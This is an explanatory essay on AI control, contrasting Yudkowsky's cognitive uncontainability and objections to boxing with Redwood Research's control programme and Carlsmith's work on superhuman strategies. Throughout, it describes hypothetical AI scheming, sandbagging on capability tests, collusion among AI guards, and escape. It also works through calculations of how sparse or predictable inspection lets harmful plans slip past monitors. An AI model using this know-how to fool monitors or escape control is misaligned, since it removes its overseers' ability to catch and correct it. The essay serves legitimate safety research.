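# AI control as an answer to the claim that smarter AI cannot be contained

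## Basic ideas of cognitive uncontainability and AI control

AI control is an approach to AI safety in which developers assume that a powerful AI may be working against them and set up safeguards that should prevent disaster even if it is. Redwood Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has led work on it since late 2023. Some people were suspicious of the approach because it resembles the idea that a dangerous AI can be made safe by locking it up, which many people who worry about advanced AI had rejected years earlier.

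People who claim that smarter AI cannot be contained argue that it may think of ways out that its guards have not thought of and so cannot block. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, developed a vocabulary for this worry on Arbital, a website of linked explanatory articles. Defenders of AI control accept much of this worry but doubt that it applies with full force to the first AIs that will be both dangerous and very useful.

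### Cognitive uncontainability

An agent (anything that chooses actions in pursuit of some end) is cognitively uncontainable when an observer cannot hold all of its possible strategies in mind or predict sharply what it can and cannot do. Whether an agent is uncontainable depends on the observer and the domain. *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) illustrates this with a novice playing one of the strongest modern chess programs. The novice cannot imagine everything the program might do on the board, but can predict its limits in the wider world and knows that it will not reach out and upset the board.

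Superior skill does not always make an agent uncontainable. Tic-tac-toe is so small that a person who knows the basic strategy plays it perfectly, and even a perfect opponent can only draw. But a small domain contains an agent only if the agent has to stay inside it. Yudkowsky notes that every game runs on some computer, and every computer is part of the physical world. If a machine found a way to contact a bystander and pay him to punch its opponent, it would have had options outside the grid all along.

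The classic source of uncontainability is Vingean unpredictability, which arises because the agent is smarter than the observer. It is named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who tried to write a story about a superhumanly intelligent person. His editor returned it, saying that nobody could write such a story. The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could predict its every move could play as well as it did by making the moves they predicted. Its programmers therefore gave up the ability to predict its moves when they built a player better than themselves.

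Deep Blue's programmers knew that it would try to win, and they could predict the result of a game better than the moves that led there. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* rejects the view that people can know nothing about minds smarter than their own, and makes the point precise with a thought experiment. Suppose that before each move an observer assigns a probability to every legal move Deep Blue might make. Another player, RandomBlue, draws its moves at random from those probabilities. The observer's forecast of the next move is the same for both players, but the observer expects to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue.

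A surprising move also has opposite implications in the two games. Write EU[y] for Deep Blue's estimate of its chance of winning after move y. If Deep Blue plays z, then EU[z] > EU[y] for every other legal move y. If the observer thought z was improbable, the most likely explanation is that z is better than the observer realized, so the observer should now expect to do worse. If RandomBlue plays the same z, it has just picked a poor move at random.

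By this reasoning, if a much smarter AI were trying to escape, its keepers might have good grounds to expect it to find a way out even if they couldn't name one themselves. But the inference holds only if the AI is as much better than its keepers at escaping as Deep Blue is than an ordinary player at chess, and if neither side starts with an advantage. An AI's general intelligence doesn't guarantee either condition.

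An agent can also be unpredictable to humans while being less competent than they are overall, because it may search a part of a rich domain that people find hard to think about. Yudkowsky thinks that most anecdotes about algorithms doing surprising things fit this description. A surprise is therefore poor evidence that an AI is more capable than its overseers, and even overseers who are more capable than the AI cannot assume that they have anticipated everything it might do.

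Strong cognitive uncontainability is a more demanding condition, in which the agent can win by strategies that the observer would not recognize as successful even if shown them in advance. Yudkowsky imagines people of the 11th century who want to cool a house. They would understand running cold river water over nearby surfaces, but not a sketch of an air conditioner, unless someone ran the machine or explained it. *Strong uncontainability*, a fuller treatment on the discussion site LessWrong, explains that such observers don't know how pressure relates to temperature or that electricity can drive a compressor. More time or cleverness would not help them understand a blueprint that relies on physical laws they don't know.

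Strong uncontainability cannot hold in every domain, since any agent is containable at tic-tac-toe, so the case has to be made for each one. Human psychology is a plausible candidate because it is complicated, poorly understood and has surprised people before. Another argument for uncontainability is that the 10th century could not have contained the 20th, even though the same species lived in both, and it would be odd if the present generation were the first to know all the real laws of the universe. Chemistry looks much safer, because people know its rules and where they come from well enough to say that no agent, however smart, will turn lead into gold with ordinary non-radioactive reagents. LessWrong also mentions the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why no aliens have turned up, as weak evidence against the most dramatic kinds of undiscovered physics, such as faster-than-light travel.

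The same page leaves open how confident anyone could be, under the best conditions, of having contained an AI in a computational sandbox with no rich output channel. It gives roughly 20% and roughly 80% as possible values for the highest reasonable probability, and the definitions do not narrow that range.

All of these terms describe what an observer knows, whereas containment in the ordinary sense depends on what actually happens. A prison warden cannot list every plan the inmates might form, yet most inmates stay in prison. Inferring that we cannot contain an AI because we cannot foresee its strategies requires the further premise that some unforeseen strategy works and is within the AI's reach. This premise is plausible for a vastly superhuman AI but much less obvious for an AI of roughly human ability, the kind that most of the dispute over AI control concerns.

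### Boxing, and why it fell out of favour

The older proposal was to "box" the AI, that is, to isolate it from the world except for limited communication with a human overseer. Yudkowsky was already arguing against the idea in 2002. The version he attacked was sealed hardware with a single channel to the original programmers. He allowed that this might work for an AI dumber than a human. An AI well beyond human level, he argued, would talk its way out whatever the quality of the hardware, because "Humans are not secure." (He also staged role-plays of the situation, and called their results strictly anecdotal.)

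*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examines methods of controlling an "Oracle AI", an idea closely related to boxing in which the AI does nothing in the world except answer questions. It concludes that even this narrow design presents considerable challenges. According to LessWrong's *AI Boxing*, the settled opinion of that community is that a box is unlikely to hold a generally intelligent AI in the long term.

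Persuasion is the most vivid objection to boxing but probably not the best one. *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, presents a broader objection. An AI whose computers were buried under a dozen meters of concrete and never approached would be harmless but useless. Its builders want new medicines and machines from it, and an invention is itself a very rich channel of influence. Suppose the AI may talk only to Alice, who builds what it designs. If the designs are beyond human understanding, Alice will be carrying out steps whose purpose she cannot see, and the AI can act on the world through her without corrupting her.

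This argument is strong for a superintelligence, but it depends on Alice not understanding what she is doing, so it weakens as the work becomes easier to check. If the AI writes software or runs experiments that competent people can follow, the channel is still dangerous, but Alice is no longer just carrying out instructions she cannot understand. Yudkowsky and Soares have a second complaint, which does not depend on how smart the AI is. They point out in their supplement that companies now connect their AIs to the internet and let them run code, which makes the careful box of the old debates seem quaint.

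In the objection closest to cognitive uncontainability, an AI is viewed as a process that searches for strategies, and a box as an attempt to ensure that it finds no way out. Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* warns against relying on this, because the search may cover some class of strategies that the designers never imagined. Even if they had blocked every route, they would find it hard to be confident that they had. Giving examples does not help much, since any route a person can write down is one that people can think of. The principle therefore holds that designers should never put themselves in conflict with their own AI. For an off-switch, they should first ask how to make an AI that wants the switch to exist, and only later how to guard it.

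Containment is still worth having as a backup. Arbital compares it to the containment shell of a nuclear power plant, which engineers build even though no sane plan for the plant includes a meltdown. An air gap between an AI under development and the internet is sensible for the same reason. Yudkowsky, in *Niceness is the first line of defense* (last edited in 2017), also treats boxing as a backstop and advises designers to think at first as if it did not exist.

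### Scheming, alignment and control

The control program starts from a situation that Yudkowsky wanted designers to avoid entirely. Redwood Research's 2024 essay *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* is mainly about scheming, in which an AI appears well behaved while deliberately acting to gain power later. Scheming is an especially difficult risk to deal with because the AI hides its aims and may sabotage the tests that would expose them.

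The two lines of defence are alignment and control. Alignment means shaping the AI's aims so that it does not try to cause unacceptable outcomes. Control means using safety measures that prevent those outcomes even if the AI is misaligned and tries to subvert the measures. With both in place, a scheming AI can cause a catastrophe only if both fail, and Redwood would like companies to have both. Redwood compares this to corporate security, where a serious company makes sure that a few disloyal employees cannot do much harm, rather than relying entirely on every employee's loyalty.

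Redwood puts so much effort into control because control is easier to check. Good behaviour is weak evidence of good aims, since a schemer would behave well too. But whether an AI *can* defeat a given set of safeguards depends on its abilities, which researchers have some idea how to measure. In Daniel Filan's 2024 interview with Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt, both then at Redwood, Greenblatt adds that nobody really knows how AIs represent intentions internally, so it can be unclear whether a given change in training makes scheming more or less likely.

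To apply AI control, a developer has to sort its models into trusted models, which it judges too weak to be scheming, and untrusted models, for which it cannot rule scheming out. The word "trusted" is a little misleading, because it refers to a model's limited ability and not to any evidence that its goals are good. In 2024 the usual example of a trusted model was GPT-4. Shlegeris's evidence was that it gave poor answers when asked how it would go about seizing power, though he told Filan that he wished he had a better argument. The weakness of this evidence matters because trusted models do much of the guarding.

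AI control relies on monitoring, restricted affordances and red-team games. In monitoring, people and trusted models check what an untrusted model does, and cheap automatic checks pass suspicious actions on to a human. Restricted affordances are limits on the tools, information and communication channels available to the AI. Red-team games test the whole arrangement by having people play the scheming AI and look for ways to cause an unacceptable outcome. Greenblatt told Filan that the players should look for the best plan that any AI could follow, rather than guess what an evil AI would come up with. Cryptographers take the same approach when they study attacks on a code.

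Cognitive uncontainability could undermine this last step the most. A red team's failure to find an attack is reassuring only if the team is at least as good at finding attacks as the AI is. Redwood thinks red teams can meet this standard for the first very useful AIs but not for arbitrarily powerful ones, and it discounts the results heavily even for those first AIs. If an evaluation put the chance of catastrophe from scheming AIs below 1%, Redwood would guess that the true chance was more like 5% to 20%.

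Greenblatt conceded to Filan that "control" and "boxing" are in some sense interchangeable, but he thought "boxing" much the worse term. It suggests only restriction, and leaves out both monitoring and the use of weaker AIs as guards. If humans keep reviewing 1% of an AI's actions and find nothing wrong, they learn that it can only rarely be doing things they would object to. "Boxing" also brings to mind an immensely powerful system with almost no freedom, whereas Redwood mostly has in mind AIs of roughly human ability with a good deal of freedom, because they have a great deal of work to do.

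Redwood's essay answers a family of claims: that AIs will do things no human could foresee, that they will collude and evade detection, and that people concerned about AI takeover have already considered containment and rejected it. Redwood agrees with them that proposals which ignore deception and collusion fail. The essay's example of something no human could foresee is Move 37, a celebrated move by the Go program AlphaGo. The essay does not mention Yudkowsky, Arbital or the word "uncontainability", so it would be a mistake to read the control program as a rebuttal of Yudkowsky's 2015 page in particular.

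The two sides nearly agree about the extreme case. Redwood calls a skill "qualitatively wildly superhuman" when a human team could not match or understand it even with months of work and good tools. This is close to strong uncontainability, but with an observer who has more time and better tools. Such skill is harmless in Go, but Redwood accepts that in hacking or persuasion it would probably defeat both the safeguards and the tests of them. Yudkowsky had allowed in 2002 that a box might hold an AI dumber than a human. The remaining dispute is about the AIs in between, which are about as capable as people, better in some areas, and run cheaply in enormous numbers. Redwood's case depends on such AIs becoming useful enough to reduce later risks before any AI becomes too capable to control.

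## The argument that useful AI arrives before uncontrollable AI

Greenblatt and Shlegeris made this case in the essay that Redwood Research published in January 2024. As a company trains more and more capable AIs, they argue, it will cross three thresholds, and it will probably cross the last one late enough to get valuable work done first. They define the thresholds by what an AI is able to do:

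- *Very dangerous*: the AI could cause an existential catastrophe if nobody took countermeasures.
- *Transformatively useful*: the AI, fully deployed, could substantially reduce the risk from later AIs, probably by speeding up research and some other tasks by a large factor, perhaps thirty.
- *Uncontrollable*: the AI is so good at evading control techniques, or at sabotaging the tests of them, that controlling it is infeasible.

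"Uncontrollable" is a technical term here, and an AI too capable to control could still be safe if it is aligned. Whether an AI is controllable depends on the gap in capability between it and the people and weaker models its developer can trust, so the threshold is not a fixed level of intelligence. A developer with better trusted models, or more money to spend on safeguards, could control a more capable AI than a careless rival could.

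The safeguards also have to leave the AI useful, and Filan pressed both men on this. He expected to get much less research done if someone reworded all his notes to strip out hidden messages. Shlegeris answered that the actions that could lead to disaster are concentrated in a few places, so most work can go on with little interference. For example, an AI that spends the equivalent of two months proving theorems needs checking mainly when it sends out the finished paper. He knew of no experiment on human staff that would settle the matter.

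Greenblatt and Shlegeris make two claims about the order of the thresholds. The first transformatively useful AIs will probably be very dangerous, and they will probably not be uncontrollable. If both claims hold, there is a range of capability in which AI is worth using, dangerous without precautions, and still possible to control. Shlegeris told Filan why he cares about this range in particular: a harmless AI poses no safety problem, and people should simply not turn on a dangerous AI that isn't very useful. (How long developers could stay within the range is a further question, and Redwood is less confident about it.)

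### Why the first useful AIs would be dangerous

Redwood bases its account of "useful" on a list from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, of ways an AI company could use its own systems to make the world safer. The systems would align their successors, patch security holes, watch for misaligned AIs, compete with them economically, help enforce agreements between developers and advise on strategy. An AI that greatly sped up all of this work would need broad knowledge, the ability to make complicated plans, skill in software and research, good communication and an understanding of its own situation. Redwood thinks an AI with those abilities could probably also survive on its own and gather power, because doing so seems about as hard as the safety work.

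That comparison is a judgement, but it matters little to this dispute, which is over the second claim. The pessimists already agree with Redwood that very useful AI will be dangerous. If both were wrong, developers could get the benefits from AIs that posed no threat, and everyone would be better off.

### Three kinds of skill that would defeat control

Redwood describes three ways an AI could be qualitatively wildly superhuman in a domain such as hacking or persuasion, any of which would probably defeat control.

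In one, the AI takes openly inscrutable actions. The developer knows that it does not understand them but cannot stay competitive without them. Suppose a company trains a general-purpose AI on so much protein data that the AI can write out a new protein on request, without intermediate tests or readable reasoning. The first proteins work well, but the company worries that using them widely will lead to something terrible. Redwood admits that control cannot resolve this case unless the company makes the AI do the task in a way that is easier to understand. For example, the AI could use a separate protein-prediction program, as a human scientist would.

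An AI might also produce innocent-looking outputs whose effects people can't understand. Redwood's example is code that looks ordinary but exploits an unknown flaw in the operating system in a way no reviewer could work out, so the overseers realize they misunderstood it only when it is too late. Greenblatt told Filan that ruling this out is a key condition for control to work, assuming reviewers study the code in detail for a long time.

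The remaining possibility is that an AI produces something no human team could, even with months of work and good tools, though people might understand it once they saw it. This threatens control if the AI can do so without obviously reasoning for a long time.

These cases fit the Arbital vocabulary fairly well. The innocent-looking output best matches what Yudkowsky calls strong uncontainability, because the overseers see the winning move but do not recognize it. The protein fits too, except that the company knows it is looking at something like the sketch of an air conditioner and can decline to build it. A feat that people could not have invented but can understand afterwards is closer to ordinary Vingean unpredictability. A strong chess player, for example, may work out after the game why Deep Blue's move was good.

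Much of what Arbital calls uncontainable falls outside all three cases, because an AI can surprise its overseers without being able to outdo a whole team with months to work. Redwood also makes an exception for AIs that are superhuman only in speed or in how much they search. If people can understand and evaluate each step of a long search, the result may be manageable even if it is better than any human could reach.

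So Redwood can grant that the first useful AIs will be cognitively uncontainable in many domains. Its argument only requires that they not be uncontainable in ways that make checking their actions useless. This is a matter of degree, since Redwood accepts that actions that are merely "quite hard to understand" would make the situation considerably worse.

### Why these skills might come later

Redwood first considers an AI that is wildly superhuman at nearly everything. Developers will probably be able to run huge numbers of copies of an AI quickly and cheaply, so an AI about as capable as a top human scientist would already be very useful. An AI far beyond that level would therefore have had weaker predecessors that were already very useful.

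This reasoning assumes that capabilities rise in small enough steps for the predecessors to exist, and that developers can get good work out of them. Redwood considers the possibility that developers cannot get human-level work from any AI until they have trained one that is secretly capable of far more. It thinks this is unlikely because developers could train an earlier AI on high-quality examples of human work.

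An AI might instead be roughly human-level overall but far better than humans at one dangerous skill. A developer could cause this by deliberately training the AI in that skill, but nothing on Karnofsky's list seems to require such training, and the developer would probably at least know there might be a problem.

The skill could also arise by accident, which Redwood calls a serious concern. Greenblatt told Filan that this was among his top five worries about the approach. Language models are already far better than humans at predicting the next word of a text, a skill that few people wanted for its own sake. They gained it through the training that made them useful, and it happens to be harmless. Redwood also imagines a world in which the only large body of training text is chat logs of people extorting and manipulating each other. A model trained on those logs might become superb at extortion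 before it became competent at anything else.

Redwood thinks such an accident is unlikely mainly because skills tend to rise together. It counts only hacking, persuasion, and the manipulation of scientific results or conceptual arguments as core problematic domains. Ability in each should rise with general ability, as long as developers do not train on these tasks much more than on the work they care about. This condition is needed because specialized training can make an AI superhuman at one task without making it generally capable, as it did with AlphaGo at Go. If the premise is right, an AI wildly superhuman at hacking would also be very capable in general, and a less extreme version would already have been transformatively useful.

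Greenblatt gave Filan a reason to believe this about hacking. The training text contains few examples of previously unknown security flaws, so the obvious way for an AI to become good at finding them is to understand code and the world in general. Shlegeris added that the abilities that would ruin control are few and extreme, so a sudden jump in skill would ruin it only if the jump were very large and happened to be in one of those abilities.

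Persuasion is a harder case, because a model that learns to predict human writing has to learn a lot about humans. Greenblatt replied that people have also needed to understand each other, both during evolution and in their own lives, far more than they have needed to program computers. He saw no strong reason to expect AIs' skills to be more skewed towards manipulation than people's are. The essay adds that evolution may have made people better at resisting persuasion. Greenblatt thought that control could probably handle an AI as manipulative as the most manipulative humans, with some difficulty, but he acknowledged that manipulation might improve faster than other skills.

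*On requiring very good capability evaluations*, a critique on LessWrong, questions whether anyone knows what models are good at. Its author thinks that existing models already had a roughly superhuman understanding of the people whose text they read, and sees no strong reason why the skills needed to evade control would lag behind. A commenter writing as a co-author of the essay being criticized doubted that the models understood a writer better than the writer's coworkers did. He noted that coworkers know a great deal about each other, but that this doesn't make them superhumanly persuasive.

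Another commenter argued that a model doesn't have to be better than people at persuasion in general, because a single superhuman strategy in a single dangerous context could be enough. This looks like a real gap in the premise, since a correlation between broad skills describes typical performance and doesn't limit how good a model's best strategy within a domain can be. Redwood does say that performance on different tasks *within* hacking or persuasion is probably quite correlated as well, which makes an isolated superhuman ability less likely but doesn't rule one out.

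The evidence in early 2024 was thin. Redwood observed that language models had roughly human-like profiles across broad tasks such as programming, essay writing and research, but said this was based on few data points. Redwood knew of no case in which a language model had accidentally become wildly superhuman at a non-trivial task, though it suspected that some existed. It also thought it perhaps 30–40% likely that the first transformatively useful AIs would get much of their ability by imitating human thinking, which would keep their skills closer to the human pattern. Shlegeris's evidence on persuasion was his own experience of GPT-4, which had not impressed him. Measurements of newer models are a much better guide to these questions than impressions of GPT-4.

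### The disadvantages of an AI under control

Even without wildly superhuman skills, an AI could be cleverer than its guards in some ways, and there could be an enormous number of copies of it. Shlegeris's intuition that control could still work comes from imagining a huge supply of cheap, fast and possibly disloyal human labour. Such labour would be transformatively useful but also dangerous, since humans have carried out every takeover in history so far. Yet he thinks a careful employer could keep these workers from causing a catastrophe. He told Filan that this is "not a valid argument at all" on its own, because AIs are not humans, but that its core still holds when he goes through the differences.

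Some of the differences favour the employer, because the AI has little reliable information. Its developer can show it invented situations or replay old ones, so the AI cannot be sure that what it sees is real, or even what the date is. It may know little about the safeguards and may have false beliefs about the developer. If the developer regularly stages fake opportunities to misbehave, real ones will be rare by comparison, and an opportunity that looks extremely good is probably a test.

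The AI also cannot practise safely. A human hacker blocked by a company can come back from another address and try something else. If an AI makes a suspicious mistake, people may study it in detail, test the AI in many similar situations and retrain it in ways it cannot observe. Redwood's red team, by contrast, can fail completely, learn from the failure and try again.

The language models of 2024 could also do only a little reasoning without writing it out as text, where a monitor can read it. Redwood guessed that the reasoning GPT-4 could do silently, in one pass through its network, was like a few seconds of human thought, whereas the people designing the safeguards can think for as long as they need.

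This advantage depends on how developers build AIs. Future systems might reason at length in internal states that nobody can read, which researchers call "neuralese". Redwood thinks control could probably still work if some tasks required the equivalent of three months of hidden human thinking, but not a thousand years of it. It names hidden reasoning as one of the main reasons the first transformatively useful AIs could be uncontrollable.

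Coordination is also difficult for the AIs. Copies that share the goal of taking over but cannot talk freely may settle on different plans, and that mismatch can make even good plans fail. Waiting for a better moment has a downside for them, because the work they do in the meantime may improve the safeguards.

Redwood compares controlling AIs to securing Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange that protects enormous holdings from highly motivated thieves. The thieves can experiment and plan in private, which the AI mostly cannot, but Redwood still thinks controlling AIs is probably harder overall. Greenblatt told Filan to picture a company where all the employees are disloyal and collude, but they never go home and their employer can watch everything they do.

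These handicaps exist only if the developer creates and maintains them. Greenblatt warned that the default might be much worse, with staff talking freely to an AI that remembers a great deal, and nobody investigating when it behaves suspiciously.

### What the tests can and cannot establish

Redwood prefers to test a model's abilities rather than its aims because a scheming model would not only behave well but could also spoil research meant to reveal its aims. For example, a researcher might train a model to do harmful things in some situations, train it to be honest about a different set of topics, and then check whether it is also honest about the harmful acts. A scheming model might be honest throughout so that the researcher comes to trust the method. Testing whether a model can write bad code that reviewers miss requires fewer assumptions about what is going on inside it.

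A model could underperform on purpose in that test too. Redwood answers that testers can train the model directly on the task, and that a model with little room for hidden reasoning would struggle to resist the training competently. It concludes that control is about as practical to evaluate as security against human attackers, which it describes as "definitely not easy".

The LessWrong critique objects that a capability can usually take several forms, so a model that does badly on the forms testers thought of may still do well on another that comes up in the real world. The author-commenter replied in *On requiring very good capability evaluations* that testers only need to match what the model could get out of itself, on the spot, while hiding what it was doing, rather than find the best performance anyone could ever get from it. He still expected meeting this standard to be the main technical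 difficulty with control evaluations.

One reader of the critique wanted something like 99.9% certainty and feared that a single overlooked route would be enough for the AI to win. The reply was a small calculation. Suppose there are N strategies that look equally good in advance, and the developer has found and defended against N − 1 of them. If the defences are general, they will probably stop the last strategy as well. If they are not, the AI still has to choose without knowing which strategy the developer missed. Its chance of choosing correctly is 1/N, and its chance of getting caught is (N − 1)/N. With twenty strategies, it succeeds 5% of the time and the developer catches it 95% of the time. (The calculation treats catching the AI as a win, as Redwood does.)

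The calculation is sound if the strategies the red team found are a fair sample of those open to the AI. Cognitive uncontainability is a reason to doubt that they are. If the AI searches among strategies that people find hard to think about, a red team could test a thousand plans and learn little about the one the AI would use. The commenter put the chance at about 10–20% that early transformatively useful AIs would have some capability so unlike anything humans would think of that the defences would not carry over to it, though he expected good warning signs if so. Pessimists would presumably put the chance higher, but even this estimate is high enough to take their worry seriously.

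### Why a measured 1% becomes 5 to 20%

If tests measured a risk below 1%, Redwood would put the true risk at 5% to 20%, because the red team might have missed a good attack or the AI might have hidden its abilities.

A simple model shows what this implies. Let m be the risk that the evaluation reports, q the chance that the evaluation is badly misleading, and r the risk of catastrophe if it is. Then

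true risk = (1 − q) × m + q × r.

Redwood gives no such breakdown, but with m at 1% and r at one half, its range corresponds to a q of roughly 8% to 39%. Under this model, better test results soon stop being reassuring. If q is 10% and r is one half, cutting the measured risk from 1% to 0.1% lowers the true risk only from 5.9% to 5.1%. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the test is wrong, so a developer at that point would do better to improve the test.

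The 5% to 20% risk also applies only if the AIs are scheming. The overall risk from scheming is that figure multiplied by the chance that they are. In Redwood's example, a 10% chance of scheming and a 10% risk given scheming make an overall risk of 1%. Redwood doubts that developers could use very conservative tests to reduce the risk given scheming much further for transformatively useful AIs, because it expects such tests to be too hard to pass. A low overall risk under this plan therefore depends partly on scheming being unlikely, whether through successful alignment work or luck.

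### Which premises evidence could settle

Researchers can test several of the premises. They can measure whether skill in hacking and persuasion keeps pace with skill in research, how much AIs reason without writing anything down, and how much useful work an AI still does under heavy monitoring. They can also look for better evidence that the models developers trust are not scheming. Redwood says it would be much more pessimistic if every model smarter than GPT-3 were carefully colluding against its developers.

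Greenblatt and Shlegeris believe that an AI without wildly superhuman skills could not get around careful control, but they say this belief is harder to justify succinctly. For every technique they have considered, an untrusted model could defeat it under some conditions. They are optimistic mostly because they have thought through many cases and concluded that it would be very hard to defeat all the practical techniques at once.

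Relying on case-by-case reasoning is awkward for the argument, since the original worry was that people can only think through the cases that occur to them. Redwood's best defence is the premise that an AI's skills rise together. If the AI's abilities are close to human ones in the domains that matter, the cases that occur to skilled humans are a reasonable guide to what the AI would try. But the argument also uses that premise to rule out the three kinds of wildly superhuman skill, so if the premise failed, both parts of the argument would weaken.

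The conclusion is also about what a careful company *could* do. Redwood guesses that control might take 10% of a company's resources by the time AI assistance has doubled the speed of its work. Shlegeris told Filan it wasn't clear to him that AI companies would take the measures he was describing.

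## Uncontainability as a matter of degree

Arbital's definition of cognitive uncontainability is a yes-or-no test, and almost any AI worth guarding will count as uncontainable in some domain. Redwood treats containment as a matter of degree, but it is considering a different quantity, how likely a harmful plan is to succeed. An uncontainable AI may still be unlikely to succeed, because its keepers can stop a plan in several ways. They can foresee it and block it in advance, recognize it while the AI is carrying it out, or have a safeguard in place that blocks the result even though they neither foresaw nor recognized the plan.

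Banks rely on all three. A bank can't list every fraud a clever clerk might invent, but its auditors may notice that the books don't balance. If the clerk can only move small sums, even a fraud that nobody notices will not ruin the bank.

### Foreseeing, recognizing and blocking

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith separated foreseeing from recognizing in a 2025 essay, the seventh in his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He thinks the core difficulty in restricting an AI's options is what he calls superhuman strategies. These are ways of seeking power that humans could not have come up with themselves, or could not recognize as a problem while the AI was pursuing them, or both. Since a strategy can have either property without the other, there are four cases, which leave the keepers in quite different positions:

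| | People could recognize it under way | People could not recognize it under way |
|---|---|---|
| **People could have thought of it** | Keepers can close the route in advance or catch the AI in the act | Keepers have to close the route in advance, and may miss one |
| **People could not have thought of it** | Keepers have to catch the AI in the act | Keepers need a barrier that works whatever the plan is, or help from something smarter than they are |

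The old argument against boxing establishes that people cannot think of everything a smarter AI might try. That rules out the top row of the table, but overseers are in serious trouble only in the bottom right-hand cell. Carlsmith points out that overseers only need to recognize a harmful plan while it is happening, which is easier than thinking of every plan and patching every hole in advance.

Under strong uncontainability, an observer would not see that the winning strategy works even when looking straight at it. This takes the advantage away only when the steps also look ordinary. Carlsmith's question is whether people can recognize a strategy as a *problem*, which requires less than understanding why it would succeed. Yudkowsky's 11th-century people would not know that an air conditioner cools a house, but they would notice a stranger assembling an unfamiliar machine in the cellar, and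 they could tell him to stop.

A defender who can think of a plan may still fail to stop it. Carlsmith imagines two equally skilled robbers, one trying to steal a painting from a museum and the other protecting it. The defender could have devised any of the thefts himself, but he realizes that there are an enormous number of them, that most look innocent until it is too late, and that he cannot block them all. So keepers can lose to an AI that is no cleverer than they are, and moderate capability does not guarantee safety. Redwood hopes that general defences would cover many attacks at once.

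The same gap affects red-team tests. If Bob tried hard to escape from a prison and failed, and Fred is about as smart as Bob, Fred will probably fail too, but he may think of something Bob didn't.

Blocking differs from foreseeing or recognizing because a barrier can work without anyone knowing what the AI plans to do. Carlsmith compares oversight to a prison's guards, and static measures that make an environment harder to escape to its bars. The bars stop a prisoner whatever he had in mind, but the keepers do need to know the bars and every way around them. Yudkowsky's tic-tac-toe machine, which pays a bystander to punch its opponent, gets past a sound limit because the limit applied only to the grid. Carlsmith has a similar worry about testing an AI in an imitation of the real environment. A superintelligence might be able to affect a material in some strange way that nobody knows about,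 and the testers might have built the imitation from a different material, so the test could miss the danger.

Containing an AI with barriers requires people to understand the physical and digital world around it, rather than its mind. This helps in areas people understand well, such as ordinary chemistry. It helps much less with hacking or persuasion, where the barriers are people or software full of undiscovered flaws.

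### Scarce, slow, opposed and half blind

Even overseers who could recognize every harmful plan might miss one. Carlsmith lists four problems that make the core difficulty worse: oversight may be too expensive to apply to everything, it may be too slow, the AI may work against it, and nobody can see clearly how the AI is thinking.

The cost problem allows a simple calculation. Suppose the keepers check each action independently with probability p, a plan needs n harmful actions, and a single check is enough to expose it. The chance that the plan goes through with none of its harmful actions checked is

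(1 − p)ⁿ.

If overseers check one action in ten and a plan needs only one harmful action, the chance that the AI carries it out unchecked is 90%. If the plan needs twenty harmful actions, the chance falls to about 12%, so the same inspection rate is nearly useless against the first plan and fairly good against the second. The odds are worse for the overseers in Carlsmith's own example, where an AI needs five harmful actions to escape and they check one action in a thousand. That AI has a 99.5% chance of escaping unchecked.

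The same formula gives the inspection rate needed to keep the chance that a harmful plan goes entirely unchecked down to 1%. The keepers have to check 99% of actions if one is enough to do the damage, about 60% if it takes five, and about 21% if it takes twenty. A barrier that doesn't stop the AI can therefore still help by forcing it to take more harmful steps, since the same inspection rate is then more likely to catch at least one of them.

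The formula assumes that an inspector who looks at a harmful action will recognize it as harmful. If an inspector recognizes it only with probability d, the chance that nobody catches the plan becomes (1 − pd)ⁿ. With p at 0.1, d at 0.5 and twenty actions, this is about 0.36. But this version assumes that each check is an independent chance to recognize the harm. Suppose instead that inspectors would recognize half of all plans at any step and the other half at none. The average rate of recognition is the same, but the chance that a plan gets through is now about 0.56, and it never drops below 0.5 however many steps the plan takes. Cognitive uncontainability is a worry about this second case, in which one gap in the inspectors' understanding hides a whole plan from them, so more inspection of the same kind would not reveal it.

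Slow oversight reduces the number of checks that can stop a plan. Carlsmith mentions an automatic process that flags a problem promptly, while the person who has to act on it doesn't arrive until the next morning. Suppose a plan takes twenty harmful actions and one action in ten is checked. If the keepers can respond in time only to checks on the first five actions, the plan's chance of success rises from 0.12 to 0.59. Keepers may also recognize a plan in time but have no safe way to stop it. Carlsmith's extreme example is a country that relies on its AIs during a war, sees signs of a takeover, and cannot freeze them without inviting an invasion. He thinks such cases are less central because there is usually a safe fallback.

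He doesn't think cost and delay are the deepest problems either. If the keepers have trustworthy AI overseers that are at least as good as human ones, and far cheaper and faster, then how many actions they can check, and how soon, depends mainly on how much computing power they are willing to use.

Adversarial behaviour is harder to counter. The guarded AI may hide its abilities during tests. Other AIs that help guard it may approve harmful actions or leave weaknesses in the defences they are meant to strengthen. The formula also assumes that the AI cannot predict which actions the keepers will check. An AI that can, like a dishonest employee who knows the auditors' schedule, is much more likely to escape detection than the formula implies.

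Opacity mostly affects recognition. The internals of today's models are hard to interpret, so keepers usually have to judge an action by how it looks. If they could see the reasoning behind an innocent-looking step, many plans would move out of the bottom right-hand cell. Carlsmith warns that seeing the reasoning might eventually stop helping, because reasoning far beyond the human level could be hard to follow even if all of it were visible.

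### Why a superintelligence needs guards of its own kind

People can restrict an AI's options by limiting its abilities or by changing its environment. Carlsmith observes that the first approach fails for a superintelligence by definition, since a superintelligence is vastly better than humans at every cognitive task, so only the second remains. He thinks humans could neither devise nor detect some of its strategies. If so, the people containing it will need superhuman ability of their own to recognize such strategies in progress or to anticipate and block them.

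He calls the premise about those strategies "extremely plausible" but does not try to prove it, and it is hard to see how anyone could. But the premise matches what Redwood concedes about wildly superhuman skill in hacking and persuasion, so neither side has much reason to contest it.

The help might come from a combination of people and AIs that are weaker, narrower or less independent than the superintelligence, arranged so that together they judge better than any person could. Carlsmith thinks that occasional access to superhuman advice would still be very valuable even if the advice were slow and took a lot of resources to produce, much as occasional human review is valuable in guarding weaker AIs.

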